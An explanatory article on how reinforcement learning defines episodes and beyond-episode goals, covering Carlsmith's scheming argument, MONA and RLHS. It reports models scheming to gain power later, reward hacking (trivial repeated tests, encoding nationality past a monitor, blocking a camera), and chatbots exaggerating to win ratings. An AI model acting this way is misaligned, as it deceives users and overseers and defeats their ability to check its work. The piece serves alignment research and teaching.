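# What counts as an episode, and as a beyond-episode goal, in training AI models

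## How training credits behaviour, and the ordinary meaning of "episode"

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards that follow its actions, an episode is one complete run through a task, such as a game of chess or a robot's trip through a maze. AI safety researchers also use the term when they ask whether training could produce a model with beyond-episode goals, which are goals that extend past the period over which training rewards the model. The term is harder to apply to modern language models because they go through several kinds of training, and an episode has an obvious start and end in only some of them.

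### Parameters, loss and the stages of training

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. A large language model has billions of them, and training consists of changing them. For each batch of data a program computes a loss, a single number that is high when the model did badly by whatever measure the developers chose. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every parameter, how fast a small change would raise the loss, and it moves each parameter a little the other way. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, writes this step as

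$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k\, g_k$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $g_k$ for the gradient and $\eta_k$ for the learning rate, which sets how big a step to take.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.2 to the word that actually comes next in a text. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.61. If an update raises the probability to 0.25, the loss on that word falls to about 1.39. The update changes the model's parameters slightly, so the model will behave slightly differently in similar situations, whether or not it is aware of the update or has any view about it.

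Developers of language models apply updates of this sort in roughly three stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of existing text. It always predicts from the text's actual preceding tokens, which is called teacher forcing. The loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text.

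Preference fine-tuning turns the text predictor into an assistant. People, or another model in their place, compare or score its responses, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers usually fit a separate reward model to the human judgments and then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

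In agentic reinforcement learning, the model works on tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a program by reading files, running commands and editing code. The reward often comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite, and sometimes comes only at the end. A rollout is one recorded run, from the starting prompt to the point where the run is stopped or graded.

### Rewards, returns and the REINFORCE update

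Reinforcement learning describes all such tasks in the same terms. At step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, which is a number. The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given state. In the chess example in McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026), the state is the board position, the action is a legal move, and the reward is +1, −1 or 0 at the end of the game. The lecture also applies these terms to dialogue, where the state is everything said so far and the action is the next word or the next sentence, depending on how the person setting up the problem defines it.

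Because the good or bad results of an action can take a while to arrive, training methods of this kind look at the return, the sum of rewards from the action onward:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1}, \qquad G_T = 0$$

Each return is the reward at that step plus a discounted copy of the return from the next step, and $T$ is the step at which the run ends. In a run of three steps, the first action's return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 1$ they all count in full, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, a setting that Murphy describes as completely myopic. Values in between can have a mild effect. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which slightly favours reaching it sooner. One can also read $\gamma$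 as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. $\gamma = 0.95$ then corresponds to a lifetime of about 20 steps, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, whereas the end of the run at $T$ excludes any rewards after it.

The simplest way to turn returns into updates is REINFORCE, a family of algorithms that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it raises the probability of actions in proportion to the reward credited to them. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the version for complete episodes:

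$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the sign is a plus because the update climbs towards more reward instead of descending towards less loss. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters so as to make action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The return $G_t$ decides how hard to push in that direction. When the return is negative the push reverses, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, and the action becomes less probable. (Murphy multiplies each step's term by a further power of $\gamma$, which shrinks the updates for later steps. At $\gamma = 1$ the two versions agree.)

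### A three-step example

Suppose an agent has to repair a program. It reads the error log, which takes time, so the reward is −1. It writes a working patch and gets +4. Then it needlessly deletes a test file and gets −2, and the run ends. In the table, the columns for $r_0$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ give the factor that multiplies each reward in each action's return, and the last three columns give the return for three values of $\gamma$.

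| Action | $r_0 = -1$ | $r_1 = +4$ | $r_2 = -2$ | Return, $\gamma = 1$ | Return, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Return, $\gamma = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 1 | $\gamma$ | $\gamma^2$ | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Write the patch | 0 | 1 | $\gamma$ | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Delete the test file | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

To see what the update does to behaviour, suppose that at each step the agent was choosing between two equally likely options, that each option has its own adjustable score, and that the usual softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, one update moves the probability of reading the log from 0.5 to about 0.525 and that of writing the patch to about 0.55, while the probability of deleting the file drops to about 0.45. (In a real network the same parameters serve every state, so the three pushes would also interfere with one another.)

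Reading the log earned a negative reward, so the update makes that action rarer at $\gamma = 0$, but it makes it more common at $\gamma = 1$ because the +4 that came one step later then counts towards it. The update doesn't need any information about why reading the log was useful.

The table contains zeros because REINFORCE credits each action only with the rewards that come after it. A cruder method would credit every action with the total for the whole run, here +1, and so would make deleting the file slightly more likely on this occasion. Murphy multiplies out the cruder formula and gets one term for each pairing of an action with a reward. The terms that pair an action with an earlier reward average to zero over many runs, because a reward cannot depend on an action the agent has not yet taken. Dropping these terms removes a good deal of noise without changing the average update.

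The sum also includes only the rewards in the table. If a customer discovers a security hole in the patch a week later, there is no $r_3$ to reflect it, so writing the patch gets the same credit as if the patch had been flawless. For the hole to count, someone would have to delay the update until the news came in and then enter it as a reward.

Developers seldom use the raw return. They subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the expected return from that state, and call the difference the advantage. If agents that have read the log usually get a return of 3, then a return of 2 gives the patch an advantage of −1, and the update makes writing that patch less likely even though its return was positive. A baseline that depends only on the state does not change the average update, and it adds no rewards from after the run ends.

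Training this way doesn't guarantee that the model will be good at getting reward. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that the gradient is only a local direction among the possible parameter settings and may not lead to the best policy overall. The training also leaves open what, if anything, the model is trying to achieve. An agent might read the log because it wants reward, because it wants working code, or out of something closer to habit, and the update in this run would be the same.

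### Where an episode ends

Reinforcement learning textbooks divide tasks into episodic and continuing ones. Murphy calls a task episodic if the interaction stops once the system enters a terminal state. After a reset, the next episode begins from a newly drawn starting state, and the agent typically reinitialises its internal state as well. Episodes can differ in length. Murphy's example is a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on what the chatbot does and how the user responds.

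A continuing task has no terminal state. Examples include controlling an industrial process around the clock and running a robot with a long working life. The total reward over unlimited time may be infinite, so researchers either set the discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 or use the average reward per step.

The reset comes with the assumption that, given the current policy, each new run is independent of all earlier runs and policies. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE* (2020) states this assumption explicitly and says that the literature on episodic reinforcement learning always makes it, at least implicitly. The assumption holds for chess because the pieces return to their starting squares. For an agent that can write files, send e-mail or add notes to a memory store, it holds only if someone clears all of that away between runs, and the REINFORCE update includes no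 check for this.

The definition also leaves open who decides where the terminal state lies. The rules of chess fix it, but in many other tasks the engineer chooses it. In a standard exercise, a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The engineer can treat each attempt as an episode, with a reward of +1 for every step until the pole falls. The engineer can also treat the whole exercise as a continuing task without episodes, with discounting and a reward of -1 for each fall, after which the cart starts again. The physical setup and the best behaviour are the same in both versions.

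Developers have even more freedom to choose where an episode ends when they train language models. A developer could end it after a single reply, at the end of the conversation, or when a project that took thirty conversations is complete. All three fit the textbook definition. A developer can also call a single conversation an episode but train the model in a way that lets rewards from the next conversation affect the updates based on this one. The label would then be a poor guide to what training encourages.

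### Why the boundary matters for scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "schemer" for a model that understands how its training works and aims for reward in training specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Such a model behaves well in training as a means to that end. Carlsmith's subjective estimate was a chance of about 25 per cent that pretraining, followed by RLHF on long, varied, real-world tasks, would produce a schemer, assuming it produced a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its situation.

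The definition requires a period after the episode that training does not reward. A model that wants only the reward for its current episode may also deceive people, and Carlsmith notes that it might even try to escape human control if that would get it the reward, especially when the episode is long. But it has no reason to give up that reward for power after the episode ends. A schemer might make that trade. If it does, training pushes against whatever led it to sacrifice reward, and a payoff after the episode cannot change the credit that training gave.

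Whether a goal falls inside or outside that boundary depends on the training. A plan that pays off in three weeks lies beyond the episode for a model whose training credits one short conversation at a time. For a model trained on month-long projects, with the reward at the end, the same plan may be an ordinary long task. We therefore need to define the episode before we can say whether a model has a beyond-episode goal. What developers call an episode may matter less here than what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, roughly the span of time over which training actively pushes the model to optimise.

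## Two definitions of an episode: the unit developers name and the span training rewards

Carlsmith contrasts the incentivized episode with the intuitive episode, which is a natural-seeming unit that developers have decided to call an episode and that usually ends with a reward. Developers may not know how long the incentivized episode is, but a goal is beyond-episode in his sense only if it extends past the end of the incentivized episode.

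### The intuitive episode

The intuitive episode might be one game for a chess program, or one conversation with a user for a chatbot in RLHF. The choice is often sensible, because developers tend to pick units that end with a reward and a reset, and actions in one unit have no obvious way of affecting the next. Carlsmith stresses that whether training rewards anything beyond the unit is an open question for each kind of training, though these features make it easy to assume that it doesn't.

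The intuitive episode can be longer or shorter than the incentivized one. Suppose a developer gives a chess program a small reward for each piece it captures and sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. The developer may call each game an episode, but training credits each move only for what it captures immediately, so the incentivized episode is a single move. The incentivized episode can also be longer than the intuitive one. In a day-by-day prisoner's dilemma, for example, some training methods teach an agent to give up reward today to benefit tomorrow's agent.

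Alex Ray, who worked on the Safety Gym reinforcement learning environments, tentatively expects that the boundaries between episodes will be leaky and will probably become obsolete. That would matter a good deal for the intuitive episode. The incentivized episode would still exist, because as long as updates respond to the consequences of actions, each update has some latest consequence it can respond to.

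Carlsmith worries that his own usage may add to the confusion, because he uses the unqualified word "episode" for the incentivized kind, while most people use it for something closer to the intuitive kind. A reader who hears that a model trains on short episodes could therefore be falsely reassured. Carlsmith recommends running experiments and examining the training process closely, which in theory should reveal many of the incentives.

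### The incentivized episode

Carlsmith roughly defines the incentivized episode, for a model acting at a given time, as the period after that time that training actively punishes the model for not optimising. He writes that, "by definition", training does not directly pressure the model to care about anything later. He also describes the episode as the span of time over which the gradients are sensitive to the consequences of the model's behaviour on a given input. The two descriptions usually, but not always, pick out the same span.

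His first example is a training process that runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023. Its incentivized episode can last at most six months, because anything that happened more than six months after an action came after the last update and so could not have influenced one.

Six months is only the upper limit. An action on 1 June has at most a month left for its consequences to affect training. If the developers compute each update within an hour of the action and never return to it, the incentivized episode is an hour or less, even though training lasts six months.

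"Sensitive" has a causal meaning here. The model's action leads to some number of gold coins, and that number then affects the update. Carlsmith does not extend the incentivized episode to cover updates that respond to someone's prediction of the coins.

### A more exact version

Carlsmith says he has no precise technical definition and encourages others to look for one. The wording below is not his, but it is one way to make the idea exact.

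Take an action $a$ at time $t$. Let $E$ stand for the whole course of events after the action, and let $U_a(E)$ stand for all the updates that training applies to that action if events go that way. The incentivized episode for $a$ is the smallest horizon $h$ such that changing any consequence later than $h$ leaves every update to the action unchanged:

$$h(a) = \min\{\,h \ge 0 : U_a(E) = U_a(E') \text{ whenever } E \text{ and } E' \text{ agree up to time } t+h\,\}$$

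To apply this, we can imagine two training runs with the same model, the same random numbers in the training program and the same events up to $t+h$, where only later events differ. If the updates to the action could still differ between the runs, $h$ is too short.

In REINFORCE, the state and action are already fixed when the consequences arrive, so later events can affect the update to an action only through its return $G_t$. We can therefore find $h$ by identifying which later events can change $G_t$.

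| Training set-up | Developers' episode | Action | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program counts the agent's coins after ten minutes | Ten-minute window | Choosing a route at the start | 10 minutes |
| Same | Ten-minute window | Opening a chest at minute nine | 1 minute |
| Test suite grades a patch at the end of a one-hour run | One run | First edit | 1 hour |
| Developers wait until a week after the first edit and include customers' bug reports in the reward | One run | First edit | 1 week |
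| Chess with rewards for captures, $\gamma = 0$ | One game | Any move | That move |

The two coding set-ups may look the same to the agent while it is working. They differ in when the developers compute the update and what information they put into it, so someone who watches only the agent's runs can't work out $h$.

The span is also defined for each action, so it can vary within one training run. In the earlier example of an agent that repairs a program, with $\gamma = 1$, the span includes two further steps when the agent reads the log and none when it deletes the test file.

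The variation is much larger if developers train one model on both short conversations and month-long projects. A plan that pays off in three weeks then lies beyond the incentivized episode for some of the model's outputs and inside it for others. If training on the projects rewards planning three weeks ahead, that habit could also appear in the conversations, since the same parameters produce both kinds of output. To be safe, one can call a goal beyond-episode only if it reaches past the largest $h$ of any action in training. By that standard, a three-week goal in this model is not beyond-episode, even if it appears in a two-minute chat.

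The definition leaves several matters open:

- **How strongly later events count.** With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps after an action enters its return multiplied by about 0.00004. The reward still lies inside $h$, but its effect would be hard to detect.
- **Which events inside the span count.** An hour-long run may include a security hole that the test suite does not check for. The hole appears within the hour and still has no effect on the update.
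- **Which courses of events to compare.** A conversation may last five minutes or five hours, depending on the user. If every possible conversation counts, $h$ for the opening reply is as long as the longest conversation the system allows. If only likely ones count, somebody has to say how likely.
- **Which updates are updates to the action.** Suppose an e-mail that the model sends on Monday changes the tasks it receives on Friday. Friday's updates change the same parameters that produced Monday's e-mail. If we counted them as updates to the e-mail, $h$ could run to the end of training wherever actions affect later tasks.

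Carlsmith's phrase about behaviour "on a given input" suggests the narrower reading, which counts only the updates that credit or blame the e-mail itself. Those updates are easy to isolate in REINFORCE because each action has its own term in the sum. This is harder with methods that average rewards across runs, or when developers compare whole models and keep the best one.

### What the definition does and does not guarantee

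People often merge three claims about outcomes that come after the incentivized episode:

- The updates do not react to those outcomes.
- Training does not favour models that care about those outcomes.
- Training does not produce models that care about those outcomes.

The definition guarantees only that the updates do not respond to what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith's gold-coin example shows why the other two claims need separate arguments. If developers train a model to get as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes, it might learn to want as many as possible in that time, or as many as possible over all time.

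If every training task is a room with coins on the floor, both goals lead the model to pick up coins as fast as it can. The rewards are then the same, and training reinforces each action by the same amount under either goal. A model with the all-time goal can do well here without knowing about its training or trying to manipulate it.

The goals lead to different behaviour when the model can give up coins now to get more later. Suppose some rooms contain a mine. The model can pick up 5 coins from the floor, or it can spend the ten minutes opening the mine, which yields 1 coin within the window and 100 the next day. If the baseline for the room is 4, picking up the coins has an advantage of +1 and opening the mine has an advantage of −3, so the update makes the model more likely to pick up the coins and less likely to open the mine. The 100 coins arrive too late to affect the update.

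Training therefore works against the all-time goal in rooms with a mine, but not in rooms without one. Carlsmith suggests that developers could deliberately search for situations like the mined rooms and train on them, which is a form of adversarial training. Even if training includes a few mines, the goal might survive because of what he calls slack, the degree to which training allows a model to perform less than perfectly.

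Carlsmith also draws an analogy with evolution. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it cannot have selected for or against any creature because of what its actions would cause in a trillion years. Yet some people try to influence outcomes on that timescale, including some longtermists, who think improving the far future is a moral priority.

The analogy is good evidence that a process can produce agents that care about outcomes that never influenced it. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because humans are only one case, and people who care about the far future usually came to do so through argument and culture, which may have no close counterpart in neural network training.

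Training could favour the all-time goal rather than just leave it in place, even if no coin that arrives after ten minutes ever affects an update. Carlsmith supposes that the two goals earn the same reward but that the all-time goal is simpler, perhaps because it does not need a time limit. If gradient descent has an inductive bias towards simplicity, meaning that it tends to find simpler solutions among those that score equally well, it would tend to produce the all-time goal.

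He accepts that one could describe this as training "selecting for" the longer-term goal. But he would not call it direct pressure, because a model with the ten-minute goal and the same abilities could earn just as much reward. That model could keep ignoring everything after ten minutes without gradient descent pushing it to stop.

Training could also favour a long-term goal because the goal leads the model to scheme. Suppose a model understands how its training works but does not try especially hard to get reward. If an update gave it a long-term goal, it might start trying harder, because high reward now would help it gain power later. The extra reward would arrive within the episode, so training would reinforce the change that led to it. Carlsmith sees a serious difficulty here, since gradient descent would have to reach the new goal through tiny changes that each improve reward, but he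 doesn't feel able to rule out the possibility.

### The objection that only the causes are known

A reader who commented on the online version of Carlsmith's section argued that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused. The reader objected mainly to a claim later in the report. Carlsmith writes there that the most salient reason not to expect beyond-episode goals to arise naturally is that, by definition, the gradients do not directly pressure the model to have them.

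1. The definition of the episode identifies which events cause the updates. These events all lie within the episode.
2. Each update changes the model, and the changed model may behave differently both within the episode and after it. Both changes are equally direct results of the update, although the later behaviour is harder to predict.
3. Training puts pressure on a model to have a goal whenever good performance within the episode makes that goal more likely. This can be true even if models without the goal can perform just as well.
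4. Whether good performance makes a long-term goal more likely depends on how the two are correlated, and a definition cannot tell us that.

So nobody can know by definition that training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about later outcomes. The commenter proposes the name "incentivizing episode" because we know which period does the incentivizing but have to find out what it incentivizes. Arithmetic illustrates the point about directness. Someone who keeps a number $x$ small also keeps $x^2$ small, and it makes no difference that they were adjusting $x$.

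The commenter's main example is a training process that deliberately rewards a model for caring about what happens after some time $t$. Developers could reward behaviour that suggests such caring. Or, if they had excellent tools for interpreting neural networks, they could look for internal patterns that indicate it and reward those.

Suppose the developers scan the network one second after each action, compute the reward from the scan alone and update the model at once. Nothing that happens after that second can change the update, so $h$ is at most one second. But the developers are trying as hard as they can to train the model to care about next year. A model that cared only about the next second would get less reward, and the update would push it to change.

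So the updates do not depend on next year's outcomes, yet training strongly favours a model that cares about them. Training may not produce such a model, since the model might learn to display the patterns the scan looks for without having the goal. The commenter admits the example is contrived, but offers it because ordinary rewards may have similar effects that are harder to notice.

If "direct pressure" has its ordinary meaning, the example shows that a short span doesn't imply an absence of direct pressure. The definition of the span still holds, because $h$ is well defined and very short. One could reply that pressure is direct only when later outcomes themselves affect the gradients, which is close to how Carlsmith explains the phrase in the case of the coins. That would make the absence of direct pressure true by definition, but it would only repeat that later outcomes don't affect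 the updates, and would give no reason to expect models to lack long-term goals.

Much of this is already in Carlsmith's text, where he concedes that a longer-term goal can sometimes earn more reward than a shorter one. The all-time goal might be simpler, freeing up some of the model's capacity for finding coins, so that it finds more of them within the ten minutes. Or a company might want a model that pursues long-term profit, and might immediately reward actions that seem likely to bring it. The model could aim only for the immediate reward. But if the company's oversight is good enough, the policy that earns the most reward may be to actually pursue long-term profit.

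Carlsmith writes that in these cases it is more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the longer-term goal. He still calls the goal beyond-episode, because it concerns outcomes that come too late to affect the gradients. His two descriptions of the incentivized episode therefore conflict here. The period that training punishes the model for not optimising would have to include the company's later profits, whereas the period whose events can affect the updates ends when the company gives the reward. He chooses the latter, and admits that a precise definition might get tricky.

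The choice is reasonable, but it means giving up the "by definition" part of Carlsmith's first description. He and the commenter then agree that training on short-term reward can favour long-term goals, but the question of how often remains open. The commenter expects that good performance will rarely require a long-term goal but will often make one somewhat more likely, and is less sure how often training would favour long-term goals over short-term ones, aside from any advantage they have from being simpler or more common. The commenter also accepts that the consequences for Carlsmith's wider conclusions may be slight.

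The comment under the post had no replies by September 2025, and *All of Joe Carlsmith's Comments + Replies*, a list of his contributions to forum discussions, contained no direct answer in November 2025. "Incentivizing episode" would have been the clearer name, but "incentivized episode" does no harm if we take it to mean the period whose events can affect the updates and don't assume that a model trained on that period will have no goals beyond it.

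However, the commenter goes too far in treating directness as mostly a matter of what is obvious to us. Suppose the developers with the scanner succeed in making a model care about next year's coins, and the model opens a mine that turns out, long after the update, to be empty. Training then doesn't correct the mistake. If the model instead goes to an empty room during a ten-minute task that rewards coins, it gets less reward and the update makes that choice less likely. The length of the incentivized episode therefore limits what a model can learn from the actual results of its actions, but not what it can come to care about. Developers would have to test the model's goals to find out what it cares about.

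## Rewards based on predicted consequences

Developers can reward an action based on a forecast of its later results, before those results occur. Carlsmith considers an overseer who is extremely good at such forecasts. The model acts at time $t_1$. At $t_2$ the overseer predicts how many gold coins the action will yield at $t_5$, and at $t_3$ the developers update the model based on this prediction. The incentivized episode could then end at about $t_2$ or extend to $t_5$.

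### The predicting overseer

Carlsmith sees a case for $t_5$. If the overseer never makes a mistake, the updates can be identical to those the developers would have applied after counting the coins. In effect, information about the coins travels back in time, which raises philosophical problems. Even a good but imperfect forecast makes the updates sensitive, in a sense, to things that haven't happened yet. He nevertheless leaves forecasts out of his definition of an episode.

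The exact definition in the previous section, which depends on whether changing a later event could change the update, gives the same answer. Suppose a thief takes the coins at $t_4$. The developers have already applied the update, so the thief doesn't change it, and the span ends at $t_2$ at the latest. The definition still works, but it starts to look artificial, because a perfect overseer would have foreseen the thief and we have to imagine that the overseer was wrong in this case.

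There is also a practical reason to exclude forecasts. If they counted toward an episode's length, an overseer who guessed at the state of the world in a hundred years would turn a one-minute chat into a hundred-year episode, and somebody would have to decide how accurate a guess must be to count.

The earlier example of the room with a mine shows the effect of the exclusion. Opening the mine had an advantage of −3, because 100 of its 101 coins arrived only the next day. If an overseer correctly forecasts those 100 coins and adds them to the reward, the advantage rises to +97. Training then encourages opening the mine instead of discouraging it, even though the span is still no more than ten minutes. When forecasts are nearly perfect, the length of the span is almost no guide to how far ahead the rewarded behaviour reaches.

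But as with the network scanner in the previous section, the updates cannot correct a mistaken forecast. If the overseer overrates mines with shiny entrances, a model whose goal is favourable forecasts will earn more reward than one whose goal is coins.

### MONA: one-step updates and a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a training method on this arrangement, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It targets reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. Specifically, it targets hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

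Under MONA an action gets credit only for

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_t, a_t) = r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The program collects whole rollouts, cuts them into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward and then runs a normal policy-gradient update. In the notation of REINFORCE, this amounts to

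$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \left[\, r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t) \,\right] \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This is what REINFORCE does at $\gamma = 0$, except that the reward now contains a forecast.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In two of them, the agent was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both methods used the same rewards. Only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

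In the test-driven development task, the model first writes ten test cases for a programming problem, and another model scores them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The first model then writes code, and its reward depends mainly on the share of its own tests that the code passes. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its code did better on held-out tests.

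In the loan application experiment, the model rewrites an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. In this artificial data, the rewarded decision matches nationality every time and matches the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time. Since a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged roughly that much. The ordinary agent exceeded it by describing applicants of one nationality in more negative terms, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

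In the Camera Dropbox experiment, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the episode. The agent can instead block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, for twice the reward. MONA's approval came from the value function of a policy that does the task as intended, meaning the total reward that this policy would go on to collect from each position. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original experiment's released data. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

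When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent learned to stop blocking it. This suggests that MONA doesn't work only by keeping the agent from ever trying the hack.

The incentivized episode under MONA is one step. In the programming task, the episode for the test cases ends when the other model has scored them, before the agent writes any code. A step can still be long, since each reply in that task could run to 4,096 tokens, and MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step. Farquhar and colleagues also prove, with a causal diagram, that the agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not later states or rewards, so it may still have a reason to mislead the overseer.

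### When the forecast depends on outcomes

The protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. In one variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of a model, had it decide on the loan, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model picked up the hint. The agent's own later decision did not affect the reward, but the frozen model's decision was a real consequence of the summary and came before the update, so the episode's span had grown to include it.

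A very accurate forecast can cause the same problem without lengthening the span. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up written about three months after the paper, says that a person giving approval must not consult a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, and then rate the outcome it predicts. If they did, the agent would again have a reason to set up outcomes that people rate highly but would not want if they understood them. In the loan task, for instance, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

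A practical drawback of Carlsmith's exclusion is that human approval and a near-perfect market can both leave the episode one step long, even though they reward different strategies. A person approves only of plans whose benefits they can imagine, while the market's price can reflect a strategy that no one on the oversight team has thought of.

Heath tried replacing the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with learned approval. One simple classifier estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, and another estimated the probability that it was hacking. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything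 has no opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### A critic's estimate after the cutoff

Most reinforcement learning that uses forecasts gets them from a critic, also called a learned value function. This is a model that estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. Developers who do not want to wait for the end of a long task can stop counting rewards after $n$ steps and let the critic supply the rest:

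$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

Here $V(s_{t+n})$ is the critic's estimate for the state at the cutoff. Developers fit the critic to the rewards that followed similar states in other rollouts, so its estimate contains information about events after the cutoff.

Suppose an agent has a ten-step programming task, with $\gamma = 1$ and a cutoff after two steps. It can begin by writing tests, which carries a 1-point penalty for the time it takes, or it can skip them. The next step earns nothing either way. In ten earlier rollouts with tests, the last eight steps earned 6 points on average, and in ten without tests they earned 2. The critic has learned these averages. If the agent is equally likely to write tests or skip them, the baseline is 3.5 with the critic and −0.5 without it.

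| First action | Rewards before cutoff | Critic's estimate | Return with critic | Advantage with critic | Advantage without critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests | −1 | 6 | 5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Skip tests | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The update makes writing tests less likely without the critic, because the benefits come after the cutoff, but more likely with it.

If this run continued past the cutoff, it could earn either 10 points or nothing. The critic's estimate would be 6 in both cases, because it is based on ten other rollouts, so the update would be the same. The critic therefore leaves the span at two steps.

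That changes if the developers add the rest of this run to the critic's data and then use the stored first two steps for another update. If the run earned no reward, the average falls from 6 to 60/11, or about 5.5, and the return for writing tests falls from 5 to about 4.5. A result from after the cutoff has then affected an update to the action that led to it, so the span covers all ten steps. Determining the span therefore requires checking whether the training program reuses old rollouts.

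Even without reuse, a critic differs from an overseer whose forecasts nobody checks. If writing tests regularly stopped helping after step two, new rollouts would lower the critic's estimate of its value, and the model would write tests less often. An action's late results don't affect how that action is reinforced, but they do affect how often the model takes similar actions later.

A critic can even learn about rewards far beyond any single cutoff. Developers often fit its estimate for one state to a few real rewards plus its own estimate for the next state. Over many rollouts, the estimate at step 1 can come to reflect a reward at step 100, and an agent with a two-step span can learn to prepare for step 100. A goal about step 100 would count as beyond-episode by the cautious standard in the previous section, even though this training would regularly reward the agent for pursuing it. It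 therefore helps to state how far ahead the critic's estimates reach, as well as the span.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value function of an optimal policy, one-step training produces a policy that is optimal over the whole task. This means one-step training can also teach a reward hack. In Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera earns the highest measured reward, so one-step updates using a perfect critic for that reward would teach the policy to block it. MONA avoided this because the approval came from a policy that never blocks the camera.

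### Raters who see a simulated outcome

The model may also be able to influence a human forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A shopper might want a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from, but only the chatbot can see the specifications. In ordinary RLHF, the shopper rates the chatbot straight after the conversation, and the rating depends partly on how well the shopper expects the purchase to turn out. The chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

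In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates the shopper's decision and its outcome before the rater gives a rating. The simulation might show, for instance, that the television turns out not to be 8K. The raters in training were also simulated, with Llama-3.1-70B used for both the shopper and the world. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and tested on 1,200 further cases.

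They scored the shopper's actual benefit at 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that failed the requirement. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. DPO trains directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

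| Training method | When the rater judges | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

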